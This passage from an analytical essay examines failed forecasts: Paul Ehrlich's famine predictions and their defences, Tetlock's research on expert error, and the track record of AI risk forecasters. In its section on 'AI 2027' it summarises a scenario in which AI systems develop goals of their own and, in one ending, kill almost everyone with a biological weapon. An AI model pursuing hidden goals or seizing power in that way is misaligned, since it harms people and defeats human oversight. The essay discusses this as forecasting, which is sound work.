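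The obituary in *Nature*, published on 20 March and written by the Oxford geographer Danny Dorling, was harsher. In his own version of the text, Dorling praises the work on coevolution but concludes that Ehrlich contributed to the study of population mainly by provoking other researchers to show that the number of people is not the main problem. He also attacks the impact formula, I = P × A × T. If affluence (A) is total consumption divided by population, he argues, then population cancels out and only consumption and technology remain. The algebra is right, but population still matters because total consumption usually rises with it.

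On 18 November, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published its tribute to Ehrlich, whom the academy had elected in 1985. Demsas reports that it called him a "visionary" and gave *The Population Bomb* a single paragraph, which said critics had objected to the book's tone and its "failed predictions" of global famine (quotation marks in the original). Bolt (2026) criticised the tribute in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, published on the conservative site Townhall on 1 December, and Demsas followed two days later in the liberal magazine *The Argument*.

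Demsas accepts that a eulogy may leave things out, but argues that anyone who calls a man a visionary must explain his vision, which in Ehrlich's case included coercive sterilisation. She also compares him with other scientists the journal has honoured in the same series. In 1971 Stephen Hawking predicted what happens when two black holes merge, and in 2025 physicists confirmed it. Researchers have replicated most of the results of Daniel Kahneman's classic experiments on how people weigh risks. She thinks a scientific journal should give the same attention to predictions that failed.

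Demsas is right that the journal should have stated the failure of the predictions as a fact. Ehrlich himself had conceded much of it in 2009. The tribute's quotation marks around "failed predictions" may only show that the phrase was the critics'. Demsas's headline, which says he was wrong about everything, is unfair to the butterfly research she mentions.

### Why the misses cost so little

The simplest explanation, that the honours rewarded other work, accounts for only some of them. It fits Ehrlich's Crafoord Prize and his election to scientific academies, since people could admire his research on butterflies without believing his forecasts of famine. It does not fit Brown, who had no comparable research and won his prizes for the same analysis of food and the environment that produced his forecasts. It also does not fit the MacArthur Foundation's praise for Ehrlich's warnings about overpopulation.

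Another explanation is that many scientists shared the forecasters' wider concern. In February 1992 the US National Academy of Sciences and the Royal Society jointly warned that if population grew as predicted and people did not change their behaviour, science and technology might be unable to prevent lasting environmental damage or continued poverty. That November, some 1,700 scientists, including most living Nobel laureates in the sciences, signed the *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*. It said that humanity and nature were "on a collision course" and that only "one or a few decades" remained to change direction. In October 1993 representatives of the world's scientific academies met in New Delhi, and 58 academies called for population growth to stop within the lifetime of children then living.

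None of these statements predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve by a given date, but scientists who agreed with them could easily see Ehrlich as right about the danger and wrong about the details. The African Academy of Sciences, however, declined to sign the New Delhi statement and described population as a resource for Africa's development. In 1986 a panel of the US academy's own research council, made up largely of economists and demographers, had found that slower population growth would help most poor countries, but had been much less alarmed. Ehrlich's reputation divided along similar lines, with ecologists generally admiring him and economists often dismissing him.

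The forecasters were also helped by the fact that nobody had the job of scoring public forecasts. Television producers want guests who can hold an audience, and Ehrlich could. He appeared on *The Tonight Show* some 20 times according to Stanford Magazine, and dozens of times according to the School of Humanities and Sciences. At the Senate hearing, only a hostile senator brought up forecasts that were decades old. The metals bet is the exception, and people still cite it against Ehrlich because it had a date, a rule for deciding the winner and a cheque. But the lack of scoring cannot be the whole explanation, because by 1990 anyone who read a newspaper knew that the great famines had not come, yet the prizes continued.

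Conservative critics prefer a political explanation, that environmentalists and Democrats protect their own. Al Gore called *The Population Bomb* "seminal" and Ehrlich a "visionary", according to the Washington Examiner. In 2007 Holdren, then president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, told its annual meeting that Ehrlich was "a giant", according to WORLD's *Political science*. The Sierra Club, whose executive director had commissioned *The Population Bomb*, later gave Ehrlich its John Muir Award.

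But Ehrlich also had critics outside the right, and Holdren had some Republican support. In an obituary, Dorling criticised Ehrlich for encouraging oppressive population policies, and Demsas attacked him in a liberal magazine. Matthew Yglesias, a liberal commentator, found it remarkable how "unchastened" Ehrlich was by being wrong. Hutchison, a Republican, helped to speed Holdren's confirmation, and no senator asked for a recorded vote.

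Politics may better explain how the forecasters dismissed criticism than how they won their prizes. Ehrlich could blame "the usual right-wing" for complaints, even though Flier and Pinker made the same ones. False charges such as Beck's also helped, because Holdren's office could rebut them without discussing how good his old forecasts had been.

The Paddock brothers made much the same famine forecast as Ehrlich a year before he did, and kept far less of a reputation. William Paddock was a plant pathologist and Paul a retired diplomat. They had neither Ehrlich's standing among ecologists nor an institute like Brown's, and people who remember them at all usually remember *Famine, 1975!*

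## What research on failed forecasts says about these defences

Experts in other fields defend failed forecasts in much the same ways as Ehrlich and Brown did. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who named belief-system defences, found this by asking specialists in world politics for forecasts and, several years later, asking those who had been wrong what they now thought.

### Tetlock's 1998 study

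Tetlock reported these interviews in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998). He had questioned 38 specialists on the Soviet Union, 26 on South Africa and 29 on Canada. Around 1990 they had judged how likely various outcomes were over the next few years, such as the Soviet Communist Party becoming more authoritarian, white minority rule lasting in South Africa, and Quebec leaving Canada. Once he knew the outcomes, he asked the experts how confident they were that their understanding of the underlying forces had been sound, on a scale where 9 was the most confident.

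Experts whose forecasts had come true gave average ratings between 6.5 and 7.6, depending on the country. Those whose forecasts had failed gave ratings between 6.3 and 7.1, so being wrong had reduced their confidence very little.

The mistaken experts defended themselves in four ways. Some said background conditions had changed, and an event outside their theory had broken the usual link between cause and effect. Others said the outcome they predicted had almost happened. Those who had expected a harsher Soviet regime pointed to the hardliners' coup of August 1991, and those who had expected white rule to survive in South Africa tended to say it would have survived without F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. Some said their prediction would come true later, since hardline communists might still retake Moscow. And some said nobody should take forecasting very seriously, because politics is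 too unpredictable for one miss to discredit a theory.

Tetlock had also measured how strongly each expert preferred firm answers and simple explanations. Those with the strongest preference used the defences most.

In the same paper he asked experts about near misses in the past. Some believed that rival states always combine against an aggressor, so Hitler was bound to lose. They tended to dismiss the suggestion that Germany could have won the Battle of Britain by continuing to bomb airfields. Most often they granted that events could have gone differently but denied that it would have mattered much. Experts thus accepted near misses more readily when these excused a failed forecast than when they cast doubt on a theory.

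Tetlock warned against treating every defence as an excuse. An expert who says the 1991 coup nearly succeeded may be right. The evidence of bias comes from who used the defences. In a wider analysis in 1999, Tetlock found that the more confident experts had been, the more defences they used. Those who relied on them heavily hardly changed their minds, while other mistaken experts did.

### The longer list and the famine forecasts

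Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers some 28,000 predictions by about 280 experts, according to Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that assumed recent trends would continue. In 1968, such a rule would have predicted that harvests would stay a little ahead of population, which was more accurate than the forecasts of either Ehrlich or the Paddocks.

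Tetlock's 1999 analysis had already added a fifth defence, that the conditions for the forecast were never met. The book added two more: that an improbable outcome occurred, and that the forecaster "made the right mistake". All seven have at least a rough counterpart in the population debate.

| Defence | Example from the population debate |
|---|---|
| The conditions were never met | Von Foerster's formula assumed that growth would continue as before, and it slowed |
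| Background conditions changed | The Green Revolution raised harvests faster than the Ehrlichs had expected |
| It almost happened | Holdren told senators that the world had been "partly lucky" |
| It will happen later | Ehrlich's supporters said the Green Revolution might only have forestalled famine |
| Forecasting is not to be taken seriously | The Ehrlichs called bets a poor way to settle disputes about the future |
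| An improbable outcome occurred | Ehrlich called the metals bet excellent and said he happened to lose |
| It was the right mistake | Ehrlich wrote that limiting births would do people good even if he was wrong |

Tetlock's caution applies here too. Von Foerster's defence is correct, because he stated his condition in advance and it did not hold. The claim that the Green Revolution's harvests were an outside event is much weaker, because Ehrlich and the Paddocks were forecasting how much farmers could grow and already knew about the new seeds.

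One way to check a defence is to ask whether the forecaster would accept it from an opponent. Collins notes in his review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts Tetlock studied often said a near miss should not count against them, but almost none said the same on behalf of a rival. It is hard to imagine Ehrlich agreeing that the optimists had been right but unlucky if a wheat disease had caused a famine in India in 1972.

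Tetlock's list does not include the defences that the forecast was only a scenario, that the warning prevented the disaster, that the deaths did occur but were dispersed, or that environmental damage was the real test. This is probably because of how he ran the project. He wrote down the possible outcomes beforehand and recorded a probability for each, so an expert could not later say that no forecast had been made or that it had been about something else. The experts were also anonymous, so none could claim that a forecast had changed history. Ehrlich chose his own wording and had millions of readers, so he had more defences available. The argument that the Green Revolution borrowed time combines two defences already on the list, that background conditions changed and that the famine is still to come.

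Tetlock divided a question about the possible breakup of Canada into detailed stories involving elections, referendums and recessions, and asked experts for the probability of each. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but their totals averaged 1.58, according to Collins. People find a detailed story more likely than they should. Readers of Ehrlich's three scenarios may therefore have come away more certain of famine, despite the disclaimer.

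### Hedgehogs, foxes and Ehrlich

Tetlock found that the better forecasters differed from the worse ones in how they thought, but little in their political views or qualifications. He described two styles of thinking, hedgehog and fox, using names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain many things with one big idea and often call an outcome certain or impossible, while foxes combine ideas from many places and doubt themselves more. The foxes forecast better than the hedgehogs, but they didn't beat chance by a wide margin.

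They also learned more from their mistakes. Suppose an expert is 80 percent sure of a theory, and an event then occurs that had a 20 percent chance if the theory was right and an 80 percent chance if a rival theory was right. By Bayes' rule, confidence in the theory should fall to

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 50 percent.

When events surprised them, foxes adjusted their estimates by about 59 percent of the amount they should have, and hedgehogs by about 19 percent. In this example, a fox would end up at 62 percent and a hedgehog at 74 percent.

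Some hedgehogs replied that Tetlock's questions covered too short a period and that they understood the long-run trends. But Collins reports that hedgehogs held such varied political views that only a few of them could be right about the long run. Ehrlich and Simon also both took the long view, but they reached opposite conclusions, so they could not both be right.

The Canadian journalist Dan Gardner applied this research to Ehrlich in his book *Future Babble* (2010). He interviewed Ehrlich twice at length and wrote that Ehrlich had admitted "not a single major error" in his popular books of the late 1960s and early 1970s. The only outright mistake Ehrlich acknowledged was failing to foresee the destruction of the rainforests, and foreseeing it would have strengthened his case. Gardner attributed this to the discomfort people feel when evidence contradicts a belief they are committed to.

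Gardner's description is a little too harsh, since the Ehrlichs had admitted several errors in their 2009 essay, but he is right to the extent that they treated these errors as details. Ehrlich does look like a hedgehog, since he traced hunger, pollution and even the risk of war to population growth. However, he never took Tetlock's tests, and his single case adds no evidence that hedgehogs forecast badly.

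Gardner's other explanation does not depend on guesses about what Ehrlich was thinking. Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on Gardner's "Future Babble" (2010)* (2023) summarises it as a triangle of the public, the experts and the media. People want to know the future and trust confident speakers with simple stories, so producers invite hedgehogs and rarely check how their last forecast turned out. According to the reviewer, Gardner saw the same temptation for debunkers such as Simon, who also need showmanship to get into the news. The reviewer also faults Gardner for accepting psychological studies too readily, and one of the studies he relied on has since come into serious doubt.

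### Was the alarm the right mistake?

Ehrlich made the right-mistake argument in the last chapter of *The Population Bomb*. In his version of Pascal's wager, he argued that limiting births would leave people better off even if the alarm was false.

A comparison of expected costs makes the assumption behind this easier to see. Let p be the chance that the famine comes if nobody acts, B the number of deaths that acting would then prevent, and C the number of deaths that acting causes whether or not the alarm is justified. Acting is better when

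p × B > C, or p > C / B.

Ehrlich assumed that C was zero or less, because he expected smaller families to benefit everyone. Acting is then better at any probability above zero, and it hardly matters whether his forecast was accurate. Once C is positive, accuracy matters a great deal, as these invented figures show:

| Deaths caused by acting (C) | Deaths prevented if the alarm is justified (B) | Chance of famine needed to justify acting |
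|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | Any |
| 1 million | 100 million | Above 1% |
| 1 million | 10 million | Above 10% |
| 5 million | 10 million | Above 50% |
| 10 million | 10 million | No chance is high enough |

For voluntary family planning, Ehrlich's assumption was close to the truth. Clinics cost money, but many women wanted what they offered, so governments had good reason to open them even if famine was unlikely. B would still have been small in the 1970s, because slower population growth takes decades to have much effect on the demand for food. The argument fails for compulsory measures such as India's sterilisation campaign, which greatly harmed people who gained nothing from it.

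This defence fails most clearly for the Paddocks' triage. Suppose a shipment of American grain would save 10 million lives in India if the country could be saved, and 2 million elsewhere. If q is the chance that India is doomed regardless of aid, sending the grain there saves an expected (1 − q) × 10 million lives. That is more than 2 million whenever q is below 80 percent, so anyone who recommended triage had to be highly confident that India was lost.

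In *Beware The Overconfident Expert*, Gardner (2010) makes this point without the arithmetic and notes that many experts did think the famine was inevitable. The biologist James Bonner, reviewing *Famine, 1975!* in *Science*, wrote that all serious students of poor countries agreed it was. The Paddocks accepted that ending food aid to India would bring "immediate turmoil and possible catastrophe". M. S. Swaminathan, the plant scientist who adapted Borlaug's wheats for India, told Gardner that ending the aid would have been "a terrible tragedy". In 1974, after India's wheat crop had doubled, Ehrlich wrote in *The End of Affluence* that events leading to the country's "dissolution" were under way.

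A defender could answer that complacency also does harm, and Gardner agrees. As food surpluses grew in the 1980s and 1990s, governments cut their spending on farm research and rural development, then rushed to restore it when food prices soared in 2008. This is a good reason to take precautions against shortages that may never come, such as Borlaug's proposal to stock granaries before a famine.

But a precaution does not require an exaggerated forecast. People insure their houses without expecting them to burn down. Ehrlich wrote, in a sentence quoted by the Christian ministry American Vision, that "we should plan on the assumption" that the pessimists were correct. He could have given the same advice while calling famine only likely. Tetlock adjusted scores in several ways to try to be fair to experts who thought one kind of error safer than the other, but Collins reports that the hedgehogs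 still scored worse than the foxes.

### "When Prophecy Fails"

In the best-known study of failed prediction, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter went further than Tetlock and argued that failure can make a belief stronger. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and would rescue her followers by flying saucer. The psychologists joined the group under false pretences, along with paid observers, to see what the followers would do when the flood did not come.

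*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that the group had until then done little to attract converts. After a night of waiting, Martin received a message that her followers had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. They began telephoning newspapers they had turned away. The psychologists explained that people who have given up a job or a reputation for a belief find it painful to admit that it was false, and that winning converts eases the pain. Festinger called this discomfort cognitive dissonance. The psychologists expected believers to seek converts only if they were deeply committed, had done things that were hard to undo, faced clear evidence against their belief and had fellow believers for support.

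In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Thomas Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's newly opened research notes and concluded that the book's main claims were false. The group had been recruiting for months before December. Martin's chief follower, the physician Charles Laughead, had sent her prophecy to dozens of editors, and at least one magazine printed it. The psychologists also treated similar conversations differently. The book describes early December as a time of little recruiting, although Martin and a follower spent over an hour then explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. It cites the hour and a half she spent with an air force sergeant on 18 December as an example of vigorous recruiting.

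The observers also influenced the group they were studying. Martin's followers revered Riecken, one of the observers, as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain their absence and walked out. Laughead followed, and when Riecken asked him for help with his doubts, Laughead gave a speech about keeping the faith, which the psychologists later used as evidence. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote down the message about the flood.

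The belief did not last long afterwards, and the group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a magazine editor that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She kept channelling messages from space for decades, but the 24 volumes of her teachings that later followers compiled contain no defence of the prophecy. Kelly adds that researchers who studied other groups, including Pentecostals, a Baha'i sect and Jehovah's Witnesses, generally found that failed prophecies weakened recruitment. He also thinks scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive, because those that survive are easier to find and study.

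The historian Aaron Gulyas, quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how the leaders' wider belief in UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly replies that the missing flood refuted only the prophecy, so continued belief in aliens does not show faith surviving disproof. Kelly may also be too quick to say that nobody reinterpreted the failure, since Laughead suggested in 1955 that their spirits might have been lifted instead.

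Gulyas also thinks that the theory of cognitive dissonance survives the damage to this study. The theory rests on many laboratory experiments, but they have problems too. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues repeated a standard one with nearly 5,000 people in 39 laboratories. People who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's position. Under the theory, those told they were free to refuse should have moved further than those who were not told this, but they did not.

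### Scientists who kept publishing

Festinger's theory is a poor guide to Ehrlich, even setting aside the doubts about the evidence. Martin's followers faced a failure on a known night. Ehrlich's famine forecast failed gradually over about fifteen years, during which he moved his dates, and there was no single day when he had to explain the failure. His continued output is also easy to explain. Publishing was his job, his research on butterflies and extinction did not depend on the famine forecast, and climate scientists were giving him new reasons for alarm. In his last years he was still promoting a book about the loss of animal and plant populations, *Before They Vanish*, in Skeptic's interview *Paul Ehrlich on The Population Bomb*, which also covered what he had got wrong in 1968.

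The distinction between a prophecy and a wider belief is more useful. Martin gave up her prediction of a flood but kept her belief in aliens. The Ehrlichs conceded that much of their famine forecast was wrong but still believed that the world had too many people. Unlike Martin's belief, much of theirs rests on measurements anyone can check, so they could reasonably keep the parts that the 1970s had not tested. They had less reason to stay as confident about how badly things would turn out, because that judgement had failed.

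Tetlock's work fits the forecasters better, since he studied professionals with reputations to protect, and they offered many of the same defences. But his evidence comes mostly from short-term questions about politics and economics, and it cannot show whether a defence is true. Someone who badly wants a famine to be merely late may be right, and only evidence about harvests, prices and deaths can settle that.

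If Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues are themselves an example of scientists who kept publishing a claim that had failed. Their notes recorded recruiting that contradicted their theory. Their book described some followers drifting away and others who had hardly believed at all, but a year later Festinger wrote that 25 to 30 people had "believed completely". Kelly concludes that the misrepresentation was deliberate, but he does not claim to know whether the three men still believed their theory.

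## How AI risk forecasters have responded to missed forecasts

Ehrlich's critics now compare him with people who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone. *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (Pessimists Archive, 2023) compared his words with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks that an AI much more capable than people would probably kill them all. Ehrlich had written that most of the victims of the coming cataclysm had already been born. Yudkowsky had said that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten". The newsletter repeated Stewart Brand's question about how many years must pass without the world ending, asked by what date Yudkowsky would admit that he was wrong, and predicted that he never would.

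Yudkowsky had already accepted a date of sorts in a 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan had to pay first because he could not collect if the world ended. If Yudkowsky could earn 3 percent a year after inflation, he would expect to profit only if the chance of AI ending the world by then was above about 27 percent. The stake is small, and losing would not oblige him to change his mind, but Ehrlich never made even a small bet on his famine predictions.

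The comparison with Ehrlich came back in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) placed his claim above Ehrlich's 1970 forecast of 100 to 200 million starvation deaths a year. Unlike Ehrlich, who was saying what would happen, Coxon was reporting what other people thought possible. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected the warning more carefully, accepting that Coxon was in a position to know what people at the companies think. Marcus's headline is also a forecast, with a deadline of 2030.

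In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) argued that the computer models in *The Limits to Growth* gave Ehrlich's rough calculations a false air of science, and that AI forecasters now use charts and exponential curves in the same way. He also thinks their successes deserve little credit, because they take their forecasts from the plans of companies with trillions of dollars to spend. He calls the results "design documents, not forecasts". This is a good reason to be less impressed when such a forecast comes true, but it does not make the danger any smaller. Nobody was funding the famines Ehrlich predicted, whereas a company that plans to build something hazardous is more likely to succeed if it has the money.

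AI risk writers forecast when AI will be able to do things such as replace programmers, and whether it will cause a catastrophe. Nearly all of their catastrophe forecasts run to 2030 or later, many of them to 2100, so the forecasts that can be checked so far are mainly about ability. Checking these is roughly like checking Ehrlich's wheat forecasts in 1970, before the outcome of his famine forecasts was known. That check would have been useful, because he was wrong about the harvests and the famines depended on them. A forecaster who is right about AI's abilities has passed a similar check, but could still be wrong about what AI will do with those abilities.

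### The dates behind "AI 2027"

The best-known recent forecast of AI's abilities is "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, led the work. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

Lifland summarised the plot of AI 2027 in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). AI systems improve at programming until, in early 2027, they can do nearly all of it. They then speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further, and by the end of the year they far surpass the best humans at every mental task. Researchers notice signs that the systems have goals of their own, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company developing the systems races on,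 and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, it slows down a little and people survive. Lifland said he and his co-authors tried to write what they thought most likely on the main points, but had to invent details that were individually improbable. He recalled odds of perhaps 10 or 20 percent for the goals they gave the AIs.

When *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028, meaning he thought it about as likely to arrive before then as after. The group defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Lifland's median was 2031. For an earlier milestone, an AI that can do all the programming that a company's best engineer can, the contributor Nikola Jurkovic had a median of 2028. A team from the forecasting company FutureSearch, which helped with the timelines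 forecast, had a median of 2032, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). The sympathetic review *Thoughts on AI 2027* observed that nobody involved, except possibly Jurkovic, seemed to expect things to go as fast as in the story.

The authors set the story in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. His median had moved to 2028 by the time they published, but they kept the date because 2027 was still his most likely single year, and the others thought it at or near the most likely year too. A most likely year can come well before the median, as these invented figures show:

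| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 18% | 28% |
| 2028 | 14% | 42% |
| 2029 | 11% | 53% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 47% | |

In this forecast, 2027 is the most likely year for AGI and 2029 is the median, with a 72 percent chance that AGI does not arrive by the end of 2027. Alexander told readers about Kokotajlo's later median on the day of publication. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he wrote that changing the story to match would be annoying and suggested treating it as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile.

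Many readers saw only the title of AI 2027. Yudkowsky later complained that the title sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. Other critics thought the story should have been set in 2029 or 2030, because the public would remember the date but not the caveat attached to it. Kokotajlo replied that they would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected in time, and that only one of his own three favourite titles, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better in hindsight. Lifland defended choosing the most likely year as long as the authors were open about it, which they were.

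Ehrlich's defence that his scenarios were not predictions failed because he made the same forecast in his own voice outside them. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published their uncertainty, which this defence requires, before any deadline in AI 2027 had passed. But they chose a title that was more definite than their beliefs, so people who misread it were not simply careless. Within a year they were scoring the story against events, and they have not used the word "scenario" to avoid being judged.

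### Later dates and a public grading

During 2025, AI improved more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario, and the forecasters moved their dates later. The table shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for the arrival of AGI. The dates for April 2026 are approximate.

| Date of statement | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
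| April 2025, on publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Several newspapers reported around the turn of the year that Lifland and Kokotajlo had pushed back their predictions of AI catastrophe. On 27 January 2026 the two forecasters and their colleague Brendan Halstead published a clarification, complaining that the newspapers had compared an old most likely year with a new median. The complaint was fair, because that comparison made the change look bigger than it was. They also admitted that they had not displayed their old medians prominently, and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the front of "AI 2027". But the revision was still large when medians were compared with medians. In nine months Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of AGI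 had moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's about three and a half.

Two weeks later, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scored the group's predictions for 2025. For each number, it compared the actual pace of change with the pace in the story, so 1 meant on schedule and 0.5 meant half as fast. Averaging the results by category gave about 0.65.

| Measure | "AI 2027" | What happened |
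|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Yearly revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| The leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the best American company over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The forecasters graded themselves, and many of their judgements on the wording of the story were generous, but they chose the harsher method for the main number. Averaging all the individual predictions without grouping them would have given 0.75. They rejected that figure because nearly half of those predictions concerned computing power, where they had done well. They marked one correct prediction as easy because it was already true when they published it. They also disclosed an error in a graph they had shared in 2025.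 Progress in the length of programming task that AI can complete was 1.04 times as fast as a corrected curve implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve implied. The published curve is the fairer test, since forecasters should not get credit for a curve that nobody saw at the time.

From the overall score they calculated new dates. The story's takeoff, from automated programming to superintelligence, begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65 percent of the speed, it would begin after

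21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, and end after 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months,

that is, between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected spending on computers and staff to grow more slowly. The method resembles the timing defence, since it assumes that the story is right and only the speed is wrong. But the authors said they would use it only if events were not "veering off in a different direction", and their answer was a date that people can check.

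The story is harder to score than the numbers. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had found it farfetched in 2025, was struck by how much of it had come true by April 2026. In the story, an AI becomes a good hacker as a by-product of learning to program, and its owners keep a later model to themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious security holes, an ability that had emerged from general improvements in programming and reasoning. It gave the model to only about 40 organisations. This parallel is a real success for the story, but another that FutureSearch drew is looser, matching a line about firing "AI safety sympathizers" inside a company with the US government's decision to blacklist Anthropic. Readers who look for parallels in a long, detailed story will find some, which is why FutureSearch's author called such a story hard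 to evaluate and moved the team's forecast only from 2032 to 2031.

### The revisions of 2026

In April 2026 the forecasters brought their dates forward again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One of several reasons was that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured faster growth in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long this length takes to double from five and a half months to four. A new Anthropic model also impressed him so much that he lowered the length of task he thought an automated coder would have to manage from three years of human work to one.

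Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their grading in July, raising the score from 65 to about 75 percent. In August they and Halstead gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. They said their worst miss was predicting that AI would get much more public attention, though they wondered whether they had picked a poor survey to measure it. They also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the story.

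The largest revision came on 10 November. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR guessed that AI itself now accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that AI was therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast:

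1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

In "AI 2027" this happens five months later. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of it happening by November at under 4 percent. All the authors now expect an AI in 2027 that can replace a company's human researchers, unless someone deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. Kokotajlo wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

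METR's estimate is less certain than the forecast based on it. With other assumptions about how hard the tests were, METR got between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old speed, and at 1.1 AI would be adding only about 8 percent. METR also deleted from the public report the evidence for its view that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. But Lifland and colleagues found that extending the recent rate of progress, with no further help from AI, also leads to 2027. They published within a week of METR's report, warned that they might have made errors, and included a section on why their model had been wrong.

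Kokotajlo and Lifland, unlike Ehrlich, have mostly kept the predicted event the same when they changed its date. They have also said which assumptions failed. Their revisions are hard to follow because the milestone in their headlines has changed from a superhuman coder to an automated coder to a superhuman researcher, but they have given a forecast for AGI throughout.

The direction of the revisions also matters. A forecaster who knows that the next revision will be to a later date should make it now, so an honest forecaster's dates should move both ways over the years, though they will drift somewhat later as each uneventful year rules out the earliest possibilities. Ehrlich's deadlines only moved later. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI fell from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in 2022, rose to the end of 2030, and has since fallen by at least a year and a half. A person defending a fixed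 date would not revise it in both directions, but this does not make Kokotajlo accurate, because a median that moves by years within months was badly wrong either before or after the change.

### Earlier misses and what the forecasters said

A forecast Yudkowsky made in the late 1990s, when he was about 20, is much closer to Ehrlich's. He expected nanotechnology, machines built atom by atom, no later than 2010, and thought that by default it would wipe out humanity. He later told readers to treat everything he had written up to 2001 as the work of a different person with the same name. This is a plain retraction, but it does not explain the mistake, and readers may still wonder why his next forecast of extinction should be more reliable.

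Lifland made the opposite error. In 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two standard tests of AI, one of them in mathematics. He moved his median forecast for the arrival of AGI from 2060 to 2050. If his present forecast is right, even the revised date was more than a decade too late.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a prominent voice on AI risk, handled a missed forecast less well. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. When the six months were up, he acknowledged that some people thought he had been wrong, but said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. The original forecast had no such limit. Forecasters often narrow a claim after its deadline, although the trend Amodei described was real, unlike Ehrlich's. Anthropic has also predicted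 extremely capable AI by early 2027. People who worry about AI do not simply endorse each other's dates, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* put the chance of this at around 6 percent. It also gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, and called for more precise ones.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions as three on track, two open, two too early to judge and one clearly wrong. Aschenbrenner had expected models that anyone can download to stop being competitive, but they did not. The scorecard also lists what evidence would reverse each grade, which none of Ehrlich's judges did for his forecasts.

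### What the sceptics missed

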